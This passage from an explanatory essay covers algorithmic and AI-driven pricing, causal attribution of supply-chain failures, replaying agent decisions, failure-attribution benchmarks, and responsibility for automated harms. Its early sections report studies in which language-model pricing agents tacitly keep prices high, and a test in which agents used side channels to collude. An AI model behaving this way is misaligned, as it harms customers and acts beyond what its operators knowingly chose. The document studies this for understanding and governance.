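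This arms race is a prediction, because the businesses in the simulation couldn't learn from past sales. Other research suggests that real businesses might. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of how to govern collusion between AI agents, Affonso (2026) found that, without any agreement, platforms and sellers can independently learn complementary ways to exploit shopping agents' biases, which harms customers.

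The models in the simulation are at least a year old, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. A platform could also solve much of the problem with current models by collecting offers for thirty seconds and then showing them to the agent all at once. The near-equal choices in the search test suggest that the better models can treat the items in a list fairly when they see the whole list.

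### How pricing software can learn to keep prices high

Sellers' systems also compete through prices, but pricing programs can learn not to undercut each other, even if nobody tells them to cooperate. Undercutting is why economists usually expect competition to lower prices, since each seller can win customers by charging less than the others.

In a simple example, two petrol stations can each charge a high or a low price. Each earns £300 a day if both charge the high price, and £100 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns £500 and the other earns nothing. On any single day, a station earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does.

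Each station uses *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table of estimates, written Q(s, a). Each estimate is the long-term profit from choosing price a in situation s, which here means yesterday's two prices. After each day, the program updates the estimate for the price it charged:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here π is the day's profit, and s′ is the new situation. The program looks up its highest estimate for that situation, max Q(s′, a′), and multiplies it by δ because later profit counts for less. The learning rate α sets how far each new experience moves the old estimate.

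With δ = 0.9, charging the high price forever is worth £3,000, because 300 + 0.9 × 3,000 = 3,000. Charging the low price forever is worth £1,000 if the rival does the same. Suppose one program starts with an estimate of £4,000 for undercutting, and its rival responds to a cut by charging the low price from then on. Undercutting is then actually worth 500 + 0.9 × 1,000 = £1,400. If α = 0.1, the first attempt lowers the estimate to 0.9 × 4,000 + 0.1 × 1,400 = £3,740. After five attempts the estimate is £2,935, which is less than the £3,000 from keeping the price high, so the program stops undercutting.

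The same rule can produce the rival's response. A station that keeps its price high while a neighbour charges less earns nothing, so its program learns to lower its price too. Neither program is instructed to punish the other, but each learns that cutting its price leads to lower profits later.

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three fellow economists published a study in the *American Economic Review* of simulated firms that used Q-learning programs to choose from a range of prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that the programs kept prices above the competitive level. They responded to a price cut by lowering their own prices, then gradually raised them again over several periods.

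Some economists doubt that punishment is always the cause. A Q-learning program updates its estimate only for the price it actually charged. If it happened to try the low price during a price war, it may keep a poor estimate of that price long after the war ends and never try it again. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes simulations by other researchers in which these programs held prices close to the monopoly level, while programs that also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged priced competitively. In the petrol example, a program of the second kind would calculate each evening that it could have earned £500 instead of £300, and would soon start undercutting. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites a formal proof that this second method prevents collusion, and uses the term "spontaneous coupling" for the tendency of the simpler programs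 to gradually synchronise.

The difference affects how the problem can be detected. A regulator could force one station's price down for a day and watch whether the other retaliates. But if the programs have merely stopped trying low prices, there may be no retaliation, and *Learning to Charge More* warns that tests for retaliation can miss this form of high pricing. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also distinguishes collusion, in which the firms' behaviour jointly sustains prices above the competitive level, from the mere presence of such prices, which can have many causes.

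### Slow learning and artificial markets

In the petrol example, correcting one estimate takes five attempts. A real program may have thousands of estimates to correct while its rival's behaviour keeps changing. Calvano and colleagues acknowledged that their programs learned slowly. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, explains that Q-learning treats every price as unrelated to the others, so a program that finds £1.50 sells badly learns nothing about £1.51. A company is unlikely to lose money for years while its software experiments.

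Better algorithms weaken this objection. The review describes a 2021 study by Hettich in which *deep Q-learning*, which replaces the table with a neural network, reached high prices sooner but earned slightly less. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tests algorithms that use the similarity between neighbouring prices. These learned to keep prices high much faster than the programs of Calvano and colleagues, but only in some runs, so faster learning doesn't make high prices certain.

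The simulated markets are also unusually favourable to collusion. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that Q-learning programs stop colluding if they experiment with random prices often enough, and that learned collusion breaks down when programs move to a market they were not trained in. It also finds little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices. According to the critical review, Hettich found that a deep Q-learning program exploited an ordinary Q-learning program instead of cooperating with it. These objections are strong against Q-learning, but they apply less to language models, which need no training in the particular market.

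### Language models that set prices

Fish and colleagues put language models into the same simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Two agents each set one firm's prices over 300 periods. Each agent received data on its own costs, sales and profits, and on both firms' prices, for up to the last 100 periods. It could also leave notes for itself. It wasn't told how demand worked or that its competitor was a computer program, and the two could communicate only through their prices.

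The researchers told every agent to maximise long-run profit and added one of two further instructions. The first repeated that the agent shouldn't do anything that undermined profitability. The second encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. They ran each version 21 times with GPT-4. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the first instruction, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge.

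The agents' notes offer a partial explanation. Of about 88,000 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulations, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. Prices rose by an average of 0.039, in a market where each unit cost 1 to supply and the monopoly price was 1.925. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time. That could have affected prices too, but it can't explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

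The agents' actual punishment of price cuts was mild. Under the instruction that produced higher prices, a rival's cut of 0.10 was associated with an agent cutting its own price by only about 0.01 in the next period, and that response roughly halved in each period after. If both firms charge 1.80 and one drops to 1.70 for a single period, the study's demand formula implies that it gains about 2.8 in profit at once and loses about 1.1 over the following periods if the rival responds in that way, so the cut would be profitable. A larger cut might have provoked a stronger response than this average suggests, but the agents' caution seems to have done more to keep prices high than any real threat of punishment.

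In a further test that fits this reading, Fish and colleagues gave each firm's agent a different instruction, and the agent with the advice about undercutting charged less and earned more. An operator who compared results would have a reason to switch to that wording. If both operators switched, the average price would fall only to about 1.69, well above the competitive price of 1.47. Telling the agents that earlier profit is better than later profit should encourage undercutting, but it barely changed the average price.

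The effect persists in more recent models. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 on a high reasoning setting, using the instruction that had produced the higher prices. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 test by the company Andon Labs, involving Claude Opus 4.6, in which agents used other available ways of communicating to collude. This is more like an ordinary cartel than like two systems that never exchange a message, though the operators may be equally unaware of it.

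The market in these experiments is simple, with two firms, fixed costs and customers who never change. Fish and colleagues found similar results when demand varied randomly and when the products differed in quality, but they accept that their market leaves out many real complications. In a real market, a new competitor could enter and undercut both firms. Fish and colleagues name Delta and Virgin Atlantic as airlines that have already adopted generative AI pricing tools, but do not claim that either has colluded.

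An operator who tells an agent to maximise long-run profit has not necessarily chosen a price near the monopoly level. If neither company expected such prices, the result is unplanned, at least until someone notices the higher margins and decides to keep them. As the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, points out, the absence of an instruction or agreement also makes intent hard to prove. (What competition law can do about this, and the case of the rental software company RealPage, are later subjects.)

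### Petrol stations in Germany

The main field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Learning to Charge More* reports that Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, in a 2024 study in the *Journal of Political Economy*, found that adopting the software raised margins only in markets with more than one station.

This comparison is informative because a station with no local competitor has nobody to coordinate with. If the software had raised profits merely by predicting demand better, it should have raised them at isolated stations too. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* also notes that margins rose gradually, as they would if the programs needed time to learn to coordinate.

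But the study couldn't observe how the programs worked, so it can't show that they learned to avoid price wars. A much simpler program could have a similar effect. If a station's software matches any nearby price cut within minutes, a competitor gains almost nothing by cutting, and soon stops trying. In that case the station's owner chose the matching rule, and may well have foreseen the result. Managers could also have let the software change prices more freely as they came to trust it, which would also produce a gradual rise. The German evidence supports the claim that pricing software can weaken competition in a real market, but it is much weaker evidence about whether anyone planned it.

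### Who goes without when prices rise

Higher prices move money from customers to sellers and also change who receives the goods. The demand formula that Fish and colleagues used gives an estimate of how many of every 100 potential customers would buy from either firm if both charged the same price.

| Price | Customers who buy, out of 100 | Firms' combined profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 94 | 45 |
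| 1.69 (GPT-4 average, with the advice about undercutting) | 87 | 60 |
| 1.79 (GPT-5.2 average) | 82 | 65 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 73 | 67 |

At the GPT-5.2 price, 12 customers who would have bought at the competitive price go without, while the firms' combined profit rises by almost half. The firms have the capacity to supply all 12, at a cost of 1 each. Some of these customers would have paid 1.60, and a sale at that price would have left both them and the seller better off.

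The formula accounts for differences in taste but not in income. In practice, a family that needs a product may stop buying it before a richer household that barely wants it. A commuter with no bus to take may buy as much petrol as before and spend less on food, so the loss would not appear in fuel sales. The effect also depends on place. If the German pattern held elsewhere, drivers in towns with several stations would lose some of the benefit of competition, while those in a town with one station would see no change.

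Language models may also divide customers between them without raising every price. *Institutional AI* describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models sold several products and came to specialise in different ones, again without communicating. Customers could still buy every product, but had fewer sellers to choose from for each.

High prices can then affect the systems that allocate stock. If a shop's pricing agent raises the price of bread, fewer people buy it, and the replenishment software forecasts lower demand and sends fewer loaves. Unlike the bread shop that kept selling out, this one would have loaves left at closing time, so its sales records would accurately measure how much bread people wanted at that price. Nothing in those records would lead the software to send more.

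## Tracing an unplanned shift back to its causes

If a manager finds that a shop now receives fewer loaves, the pricing agent may have raised the price, a colleague may have changed a setting, or the bakery's own software may have sent the bread elsewhere. What caused the shift is a factual question, separate from who is legally at fault. It can be hard to answer even with good records, because several causes often act together.

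### Two orders and one stopped factory

Suppose a distributor supplies parts to a car factory and to two wholesalers, A and B. One Monday, each wholesaler's reorder system orders 400 more parts than usual. The distributor fills both orders, the factory runs short, and the stoppage costs £100,000.

In the first version of the case, the distributor had 700 spare parts, enough for either extra order but not for both. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes the usual legal test, under which an act causes an injury if and only if the injury would not have occurred but for the act. The factory would have kept running without A's extra order, and also without B's, so each order is a cause under this test.

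In the second version, the distributor had only 300 parts to spare, so either order alone would have stopped the factory. Under the "but for" test, neither order is a cause, because the other would still have stopped the factory. Yet the factory would have kept running if both wholesalers had ordered as usual.

The test can also identify too many causes. When City A lost half its supply in the earlier example, the loss depended on the cheaper haulier, the lack of a guaranteed minimum for A, and the company having only 100 units to share out. The company would probably focus on the lack of a minimum because that is the easiest to change, but this doesn't make it more of a cause than the others.

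### Dividing the cost

The *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory, divides a joint result among the contributors. It adds them one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds. Write v for the cost that follows from a given set of extra orders. A's share is

½ × [v(A alone) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(B alone)].

| Spare parts | Cost A adds if counted first | Cost A adds if counted second | A's share |
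|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | £0 | £100,000 | £50,000 |
| 300 | £100,000 | £0 | £50,000 |

B's share is also £50,000 in both versions. The shares always add up to the whole cost, which is convenient for settling a bill. They are equal here only because the two orders have the same effect on the cost. The formula does not depend on why each firm ordered, so the shares would be the same even if A's system had counted a backlog twice while B's was serving a real customer.

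The shares also depend on how the investigator counts contributors. Suppose A's system consists of a forecasting program and an ordering program, both of which had to go wrong, and the investigator lists them separately. A's total share then rises to about £66,700 in the first version and falls to about £33,300 in the second, although the events are the same. An equal division is therefore an accounting convention and does not establish who was at fault.

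*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses Shapley values to divide responsibility for a failure among the steps an AI agent took. In an artificial test where the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, the program assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct equal split. This shows that the program can estimate Shapley values accurately, but the choice to divide responsibility this way remains a convention.

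### Which order actually did it

*Causes and Explanations*, by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, proposes a definition of *actual causation* that can handle the case where either order was enough. It represents a situation as a set of equations for how each event depends on others. An event can be a cause if the outcome depends on it "under certain contingencies", even if the outcome would have happened without it. With 300 spare parts, the stoppage depends on A's order in the contingency that B orders nothing extra, so A's order is a cause. B's order is a cause for the same reason. The definition limits which contingencies count, because otherwise almost anything could be a cause.

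Halpern later tightened those limits in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), which lets an investigator hold other events fixed only as they actually happened. B did order extra parts, so the two orders together are the cause, and each is only part of it. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) reaches the same conclusion about a forest fire that either of two events alone would have started.

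Responsibility can then be a matter of degree. By the measure in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026), each order has a responsibility of 1 if both were needed, and ½ if either would have been enough. Unlike the Shapley shares, these figures distinguish the two versions, but they don't always add up to 1, so they can't be used as shares of a bill.

The revised definition is especially useful when timing matters. Suppose the distributor has 300 spare parts, fills A's order at nine o'clock, and refuses B's at ten because too few parts are left. Without A's order, the distributor would have filled B's and the factory would still have stopped, so A's order fails the "but for" test. The two orders again have equal Shapley shares. Under the revised definition, the investigator can hold the refusal of B's order fixed and remove A's order. The factory then keeps running,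 so A's order is the cause and B's is not.

To reach this verdict, the investigator needs a record of the refusal and equations that include it. Equations that cover only the two orders and the stoppage give the same verdict as before. Halpern and Pearl accept that closely related models can give opposite answers, and regard this as a feature. The definition is also disputed. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) sets out twelve formal definitions, only one of which is equivalent to Halpern's latest version. A useful report on a shortage would therefore state the model and definition behind its verdict.

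### Replaying the decision

All these definitions depend on what would have happened otherwise. With software, an investigator can sometimes find out by running it again.

The first step is to reconstruct the inputs. For a replenishment program, these include the stock counts, forecasts, costs, objective, constraints and software version in use when the shift occurred. If a clerk corrected a stock count the next morning and the database overwrote the old figure, a replay will use a different count from the original run. For an AI agent, the company also needs the full instructions, the model's version and settings, and everything the agent read. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) reports that tests on another benchmark, TraceElephant, showed improvements of up to 76.5% in tracing the causes of failures when the records included agents' inputs and context as well as their outputs.

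Before changing anything in the replay, the investigator should check that it reproduces the original decision. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed rule chose the actions, so no AI model added further variation. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved data had left out the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original run. Comparing the copies only with each other would not have revealed the problem.

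The next step is to change one element and rerun the system. If the company serving City A and Town B reruns its software with the old haulage rate, City A gets its 80 units back. If it keeps the new rate and adds the minimum, City A gets 60. To run these tests, the investigator needs a record of the earlier settings, instructions and software versions. Changing one element at a time can miss a cause, because if either of two settings was enough to produce the shift, restoring only one will make no difference. The investigator should therefore try pairs as well.

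A classical solver normally gives the same answer to the same inputs, but an AI agent may not. Shah explains that the output of a model hosted by a provider can vary even with its randomness setting at zero, because of how the provider's computers group requests and round numbers. The investigator therefore has to repeat each replay many times to separate the effect of the change from chance (the decision-driven part of order variance).

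Suppose an agent that usually orders about ten cases orders fifty, a week after its operator changed its instructions. In 100 replays with the new instructions, the agent places a similarly large order 12 times. If it does so 11 times in 100 replays with the old instructions, the change probably made little difference. If it does so only once, the new instructions made such orders much more likely, though this particular order still had roughly a one in twelve chance of happening anyway. These estimates are imprecise, since 12 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 20%.

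Long runs are harder to interpret. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) warns that when researchers rerun a whole task, later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change they are testing. Resampling an early decision also resamples every step after it, so a harmless early step can appear to matter. Shah addresses this by looking for the last step at which resampling the decision still changes the outcome.

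Comparing results from before and after the change provides a separate check, and sometimes the only one. Suppose a town received 500 cases a week before a software update and 400 afterwards, while similar towns still on the old software went from 500 to 450. The update then probably accounts for about 50 of the 100 cases lost each week. To make this comparison, the company needs supply measured the same way for long enough to show seasonal swings, and a dated list of every update, retraining and price change.

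The comparison towns should get their stock from a different warehouse than the first town. If they share one, the cases that the update diverted from the first town may have gone to the comparison towns, and the comparison would count them twice.

### When a replay cannot answer the question

Retraining can make a replay impossible. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) points out that a model that has learned from new data may not repeat its old predictions. A company that has kept only the latest version can find out what that version would have done in March, but not why the March model did what it did. It needs a copy of each version, and if it rents the model, the vendor may have withdrawn the old one.

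Even an exact copy of the system may not reveal the cause if earlier decisions affected the data. If the bread shop replays the fifth morning, the software orders 85 loaves again. The cause lies in the days before, so the shop would have to replay the whole week, including the customers it never recorded.

Other firms' reactions cause a similar problem. Suppose a petrol station cuts its price on Tuesday and its rival follows on Wednesday. In a replay where the first station keeps its price high, the investigator cannot use the rival's recorded Wednesday price, because that was a response to the cut. The records can still show what the first station's software would have done on Tuesday, but to work out what would have happened to the market, the investigator has to obtain the rival's software or guess how it behaves.

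### Can AI trace failures among AI agents?

When several AI agents work on a task together, their log can run to more than a hundred steps, so companies would like software to find the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this called Who&When, with 184 annotated failures from 127 systems in which agents tried to answer real-world questions. The logs of the automatically assembled teams have at most ten steps, while those of a hand-built system have up to 130.

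For each failure, three experts labelled the responsible agent and the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. They applied this form of the "but for" test by reading the logs, not by rerunning the agents. The work took them 84 hours in total, and they were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same errors. It named the right agent 53.5% of the time on average when it read the whole log at once. It named the right step most often when it read the log one step at a time, but still only 14.2% of the time. Random guesses would have averaged about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step.

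Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave recent models a simple prompt. On the short logs, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 66.7% of the time and the right step 50.8% of the time. On the long logs, it scored 82.1% for the agent and 35.7% for the step, though the percentages imply that the test had only about 28 long logs. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report some of the highest scores on the full benchmark, 72.3% for the agent and 52.7% for the step. Their program maps which earlier steps each step relied on, then follows errors through those links. Even by its developers' own figures, the program misses the step almost half the time.

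Deng and colleagues' program scored higher still, 85.4% and 80.3%, on a sample from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. That benchmark has 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting one error into a successful run (*ReCast*, 2026). This makes the cause more certain, but inserted errors can be easy to spot. Xu and Gao (*Auditing Failure Attribution*, 2026) found that a simple classifier could pick out 95% to 100% of the errors in two of the benchmark's agent systems, even though it looked at each step separately and so could not check whether a step contradicted an earlier one.

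A deeper problem is that labels based on reading logs can name the wrong step. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted programming agents from points throughout 47 failed runs and measured how the chance of success changed. Four AI judges gave 188 answers about where the runs had gone wrong, and only seven named the step with the largest drop. At about two-thirds of the labelled steps that the researchers tested, the chance of success did not drop. A human annotator did only somewhat better, with no drop at five of the ten steps tested. The researchers also could not exactly replay 24 of the 94 runs they tried to reconstruct, because those runs printed values that changed each time.

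Some failures have no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) used replay to check 596 failures by simulated customer-service agents and could confirm a decisive step in only 66. In most of the others, the agent gave up while success was still possible. Other failures have several causes. If both wholesalers' orders were needed to stop the factory, the Who&When definition would single out whichever firm ordered first. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers a benchmark of 289 cases that allows more than one valid answer.

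Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, trace failures by replaying them, without using labels. They simulate the back office of an online retailer, where an AI agent issues refunds, cancels orders and corrects stock records. After a failure, another model proposes a replacement for one of the agent's actions. The program restores the situation just before that action, makes the change and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times with the replacement and five times with the original action, then subtracts the original action's success rate from the replacement's, since the agent might have recovered without the change.

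Across 62 failures, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, although its lead over the others was not statistically significant. There were five failures that no model could repair. The test measures whether an action prevents a failure, which is often what an operator needs to know, but the step that the action replaces may not be the original cause. For example, a late stock correction can make up for a much earlier error.

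### Records that belong to different companies

In these tests, the model doing the tracing gets a single log of the run, but a supply chain usually has no such log. The retailer knows its sales, the wholesaler knows its stock, and a software vendor may hold the only copy of the model that placed an order.

The companies also have reasons to keep their records secret. A retailer that showed a supplier its stock levels and forecasts would reveal how urgently it needed the goods, which could weaken its position in the next price negotiation. A competitor could learn even more from the instructions to a pricing agent.

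Even if the companies share their records, the records may not match. One firm may count cases by the day and another pallets by the week, under different product codes. One may record the date it sends an order and the other the date a clerk enters it, so an effect can appear to come before its cause. If a firm deletes its agents' logs after 30 days and the shortage appears three months later, the relevant logs will be gone.

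The companies could avoid some of these problems if each reran its own software and passed on only the resulting order. In the earlier bullwhip example, a retailer's sales rose from 100 cases to 110, and the factory ended up making 138 because all four companies raised their stock targets. Suppose the retailer reruns its software without raising its target and tells the wholesaler that it would have ordered 110 cases instead of 114. The wholesaler then calculates that it would have ordered 114 instead of 120, and so on up the chain to the factory, which would have made 127. The retailer's higher target therefore accounts for 11 of the factory's 38 extra cases, and no company has had to disclose its stock or its software to show this.

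If all four companies repeat this for their own adjustments, each accounts for 11 cases, or 44 in total. But the adjustments together added only 28 cases, since the other ten were real sales. The total is too high because each adjustment magnified the others, so removing one also removes part of the others' effect. Shapley values would assign each company about seven cases, though this split is again a convention.

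This method depends on every company keeping its old software and reporting honestly. It also follows orders in only one direction. If the factory had run short and rationed its deliveries, the retailer would have had less stock and ordered differently the next day. The companies would then have to pass revised figures up and down the chain for every day they replayed.

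## Who is responsible, in ethics and in law

Even a full explanation of what caused a shortage does not settle who is responsible for it. Stanford Medicine, a medical school and group of hospitals in California, faced that question in December 2020, when it began vaccinating its staff against Covid-19.

### Stanford's first vaccine list

Stanford used an algorithm to choose which staff would get its first 5,000 Covid vaccine doses. It selected only seven of more than 1,300 residents (qualified doctors still in training), according to NHPR's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020). Many residents regularly treated Covid patients. The chief residents complained in a letter that the list included senior doctors who had worked from home since March.

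Stanford's vaccine algorithm gave priority to staff at high risk of infection, but it also used age and work location in the hospital to rank them. Residents ranked low because most were young and had no assigned location. In Talking Points Memo's *Only seven of Stanford's first 5,000 vaccines were designated for medical residents*, one member of staff objected that a nurse who works on elective surgery would be in the first wave, even though those patients are tested for Covid beforehand. MIT Technology Review published the formula and described it as a simple set of rules for awarding points, with no machine learning.

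It is unclear whether this was a software fault. If every resident had a fixed location that somebody forgot to enter, accurate data would have solved the problem. But residents usually rotate between departments, so the blank location may have been accurate, and the formula had no good way to measure the risk to people who work in several places. In that case the result was unplanned in the strict sense, at least at first. The residents' letter claimed that Stanford's leaders found the error on Tuesday and decided not to change the list before Friday's launch. If so, they knowingly accepted the result before vaccinations began.

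On Friday, about 100 residents and fellows protested at the hospital. Tim Morrison, who directed a care team there, told them that the algorithm "clearly didn't work", according to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020). The leaders then emailed staff, taking "complete responsibility" for "an outcome we did not anticipate". One neurology resident told NPR that a flawed algorithm was no excuse, because people had made it and reviewed its results several times.

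Once someone with authority decided to correct the allocation, Stanford easily did so by dropping the algorithm and giving more doses to front-line residents (The Stanford Daily, *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents*). A spokesperson told Palo Alto Online that these doses would come from the first 3,900 the hospital had received (*Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations*, 2020).

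### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum anticipated Morrison's remark by more than two decades. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), she listed four obstacles to holding people accountable for what computers do. One is the habit of blaming the computer. Another is the *problem of many hands*. When many people contribute to a harm, it may be hard to find anyone who did enough, or knew enough, to deserve the blame. The other two are that people accept bugs as inevitable, and that software companies claim ownership of their products while refusing liability for them.

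Many people must have worked on Stanford's list, including those who chose the factors, supplied the staff records and reviewed the results. The designers may not have known that residents had no location on file, and whoever kept the files may not have known how the formula would treat a blank. This makes the responsible people harder to identify, but it does not mean that nobody was responsible. Stanford's leaders had the power to delay the launch and, if the residents' letter is right, had three days to do so.

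Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we can fairly hold a person responsible for a machine's behaviour only if that person knows enough about it and has enough control over it. A machine that keeps learning while in use may follow rules that nobody wrote and nobody could have predicted. Neither its maker nor its operator then meets these conditions, so there may be no one we can fairly hold responsible if it causes harm.

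Matthias's argument doesn't apply to Stanford, where the formula was fixed and counting the residents on the list would have exposed the problem. It applies better to the ordering agents that Long and colleagues tested, because no operator could have predicted which run would produce an extreme order. But an operator who had read that study could have predicted that some run eventually would. The argument requires a case in which even the kind of harm was unforeseeable, and such cases are rarer than unpredictable outputs.

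*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, 2021) divides the problem into four gaps. A gap in culpability means that nobody can fairly be blamed. A gap in moral accountability means that nobody can explain or justify what happened, and a gap in public accountability means that citizens can't get such an explanation from officials. A gap in active responsibility means that the people who build and use a system may not realise they have a duty to prevent harm.

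These distinctions help in judging Stanford's apology. The leaders accepted blame within a day, but they did not answer NPR's request to explain the algorithm or the process behind it. Residents therefore knew whom to blame, but not why colleagues working from home had ranked above them. The failure of active responsibility came earlier. According to Angela Primbas, a resident who spoke to The Stanford Daily, the decision-makers had left out residents, programme directors and department chairs, the people most likely to notice who was missing.

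People can also blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish described how, after an accident with an automated system, the nearest human often takes the blame despite having had little control. She compared that person to the part of a car that crumples to protect the passengers, except that the person protects the technology's reputation. At Stanford, the algorithm was blamed first, but a supply chain planner is more exposed to blame. A planner who clears 400 proposals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, yet the record will include a person's approval of every transfer that emptied the town's shelves.

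### Is the gap real?

Daniel Tigard thinks there is no gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he points out that holding people responsible takes several forms, such as judging their character, demanding their reasons and imposing a penalty. One may be appropriate when another is not. The managers who never discussed the remote town did not intend to harm it, so it would be unfair to call them malicious. They can still explain why nobody was checking, and their employer can require them to start.

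Peter Königs is less certain that the gap is an illusion but doubts it would matter much. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he asks defenders of the idea to show when such gaps occur and why anyone should worry about them. People already live with harms that are nobody's fault. If a storm closes a road and a town goes hungry for a day, most people don't regard the lack of anyone to blame as a further harm.

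However, a company that has chosen to use an optimising system is in a different position from the victim of a storm. It earns money from the system and could have used another one. If it could avoid paying for harm by showing that the harm was unpredictable, it would have a reason to prefer systems that are hard to predict. The answer may be to make the company pay whether or not anyone deserves blame. Because the law can require payment without deciding who is to blame, it can often settle cases that philosophers can't.

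Another reply is that an organisation can close the gap by assigning duties in advance. Before the launch, Stanford could have named one person to compare the list with each department's staff and answer for any missing group. That person would then have been responsible for dealing with the problem of the seven residents on Tuesday. This works only if the person also has the power to carry out the duty. A reviewer who could count the residents but not delay Friday's launch would have been blamed for a problem they could not stop.

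Assigned duties are weakest where nobody is in charge of the whole system. When vans from seven companies overload a charging depot, each company can name a responsible manager, and each manager can truthfully report that the company's van requested one charger. A duty that covers the vans' combined demand has to come from an agreement between the companies or a rule from the depot.

### One mistaken order under the UN's model law

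Contract law can avoid much of this argument because it can settle who is bound by an order without settling who is to blame. The most developed international rules are in the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024. A model law is a template that binds nobody until a state enacts it. The guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with the text treats automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality. The drafters avoided the word "decision" and wrote of a system's "actions" instead.

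Suppose a wholesaler buys about 500 cases a week from a supplier at £20 each. One week, the wholesaler's AI agent orders 5,000. The supplier's software accepts within a second, and the wholesaler owes £100,000 instead of the usual £10,000 or so.

Under article 5, the wholesaler cannot disown the order solely because no person reviewed it. If the parties have agreed a procedure for deciding whose action the order was, that procedure applies under article 7. Otherwise, the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The agent may run on a software vendor's computers, but the guide's factors point to the wholesaler, which deployed the agent, set its limits and stood to gain from its orders. Under the same article, an unexpected outcome is no reason to deny attribution.

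Attribution identifies the person behind the order but leaves the consequences to other rules, such as a country's existing law on mistakes in contracts. Article 8 is one such rule, though states may leave it out. It stops the supplier from relying on the order if the wholesaler could not reasonably have expected the action and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the wholesaler did not expect it.

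The table applies these conditions to four versions of the order. A court would weigh all the circumstances, so these are only the likely answers.

| Order | Could the wholesaler have expected it? | Should the supplier have known it was unexpected? | Can the supplier rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 cases, after three years of steady orders | No | Yes | No |
| The same, but the vendor had clearly warned the wholesaler about such orders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
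| 5,000 cases, as the wholesaler's first ever order | No | No | Yes |
| 700 cases | Yes | No | Yes |

The supplier loses only in the first row. The first condition depends on what the wholesaler could reasonably have expected, not on what it actually expected, so a company gains nothing by not testing its agent. A warning counts against the wholesaler, but according to the guide, technical information may not be decisive if the user could not readily understand it.

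The second condition is hard to apply when the supplier's software accepted the order and no employee saw it. UNCITRAL considered a general rule for establishing a company's state of mind in such cases, but left the matter to judges instead. However, article 8 also covers what a reasonable person in the supplier's position would have known, so the supplier probably can't defend itself by showing that no employee saw the order.

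If the supplier has already delivered the beer, article 8 does not determine who pays to return it or protect the supplier's other customers. Suppose the supplier filled the 5,000-case order by cutting deliveries to a shop in the remote town. The shop's only contract is with the supplier. If that contract promised a fixed quantity, the shop can claim for the breach, and article 10 prevents the supplier from excusing itself merely because its software made the choice. If the contract promised only to supply what was available, the shop has no claim in contract against anyone.

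### *Quoine v B2C2*

In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a mistake by automated traders. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency trading platform, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's side stopped the platform from receiving outside prices, and most of the usual orders on its market disappeared. The platform then began selling the holdings of some customers who had traded with borrowed money.

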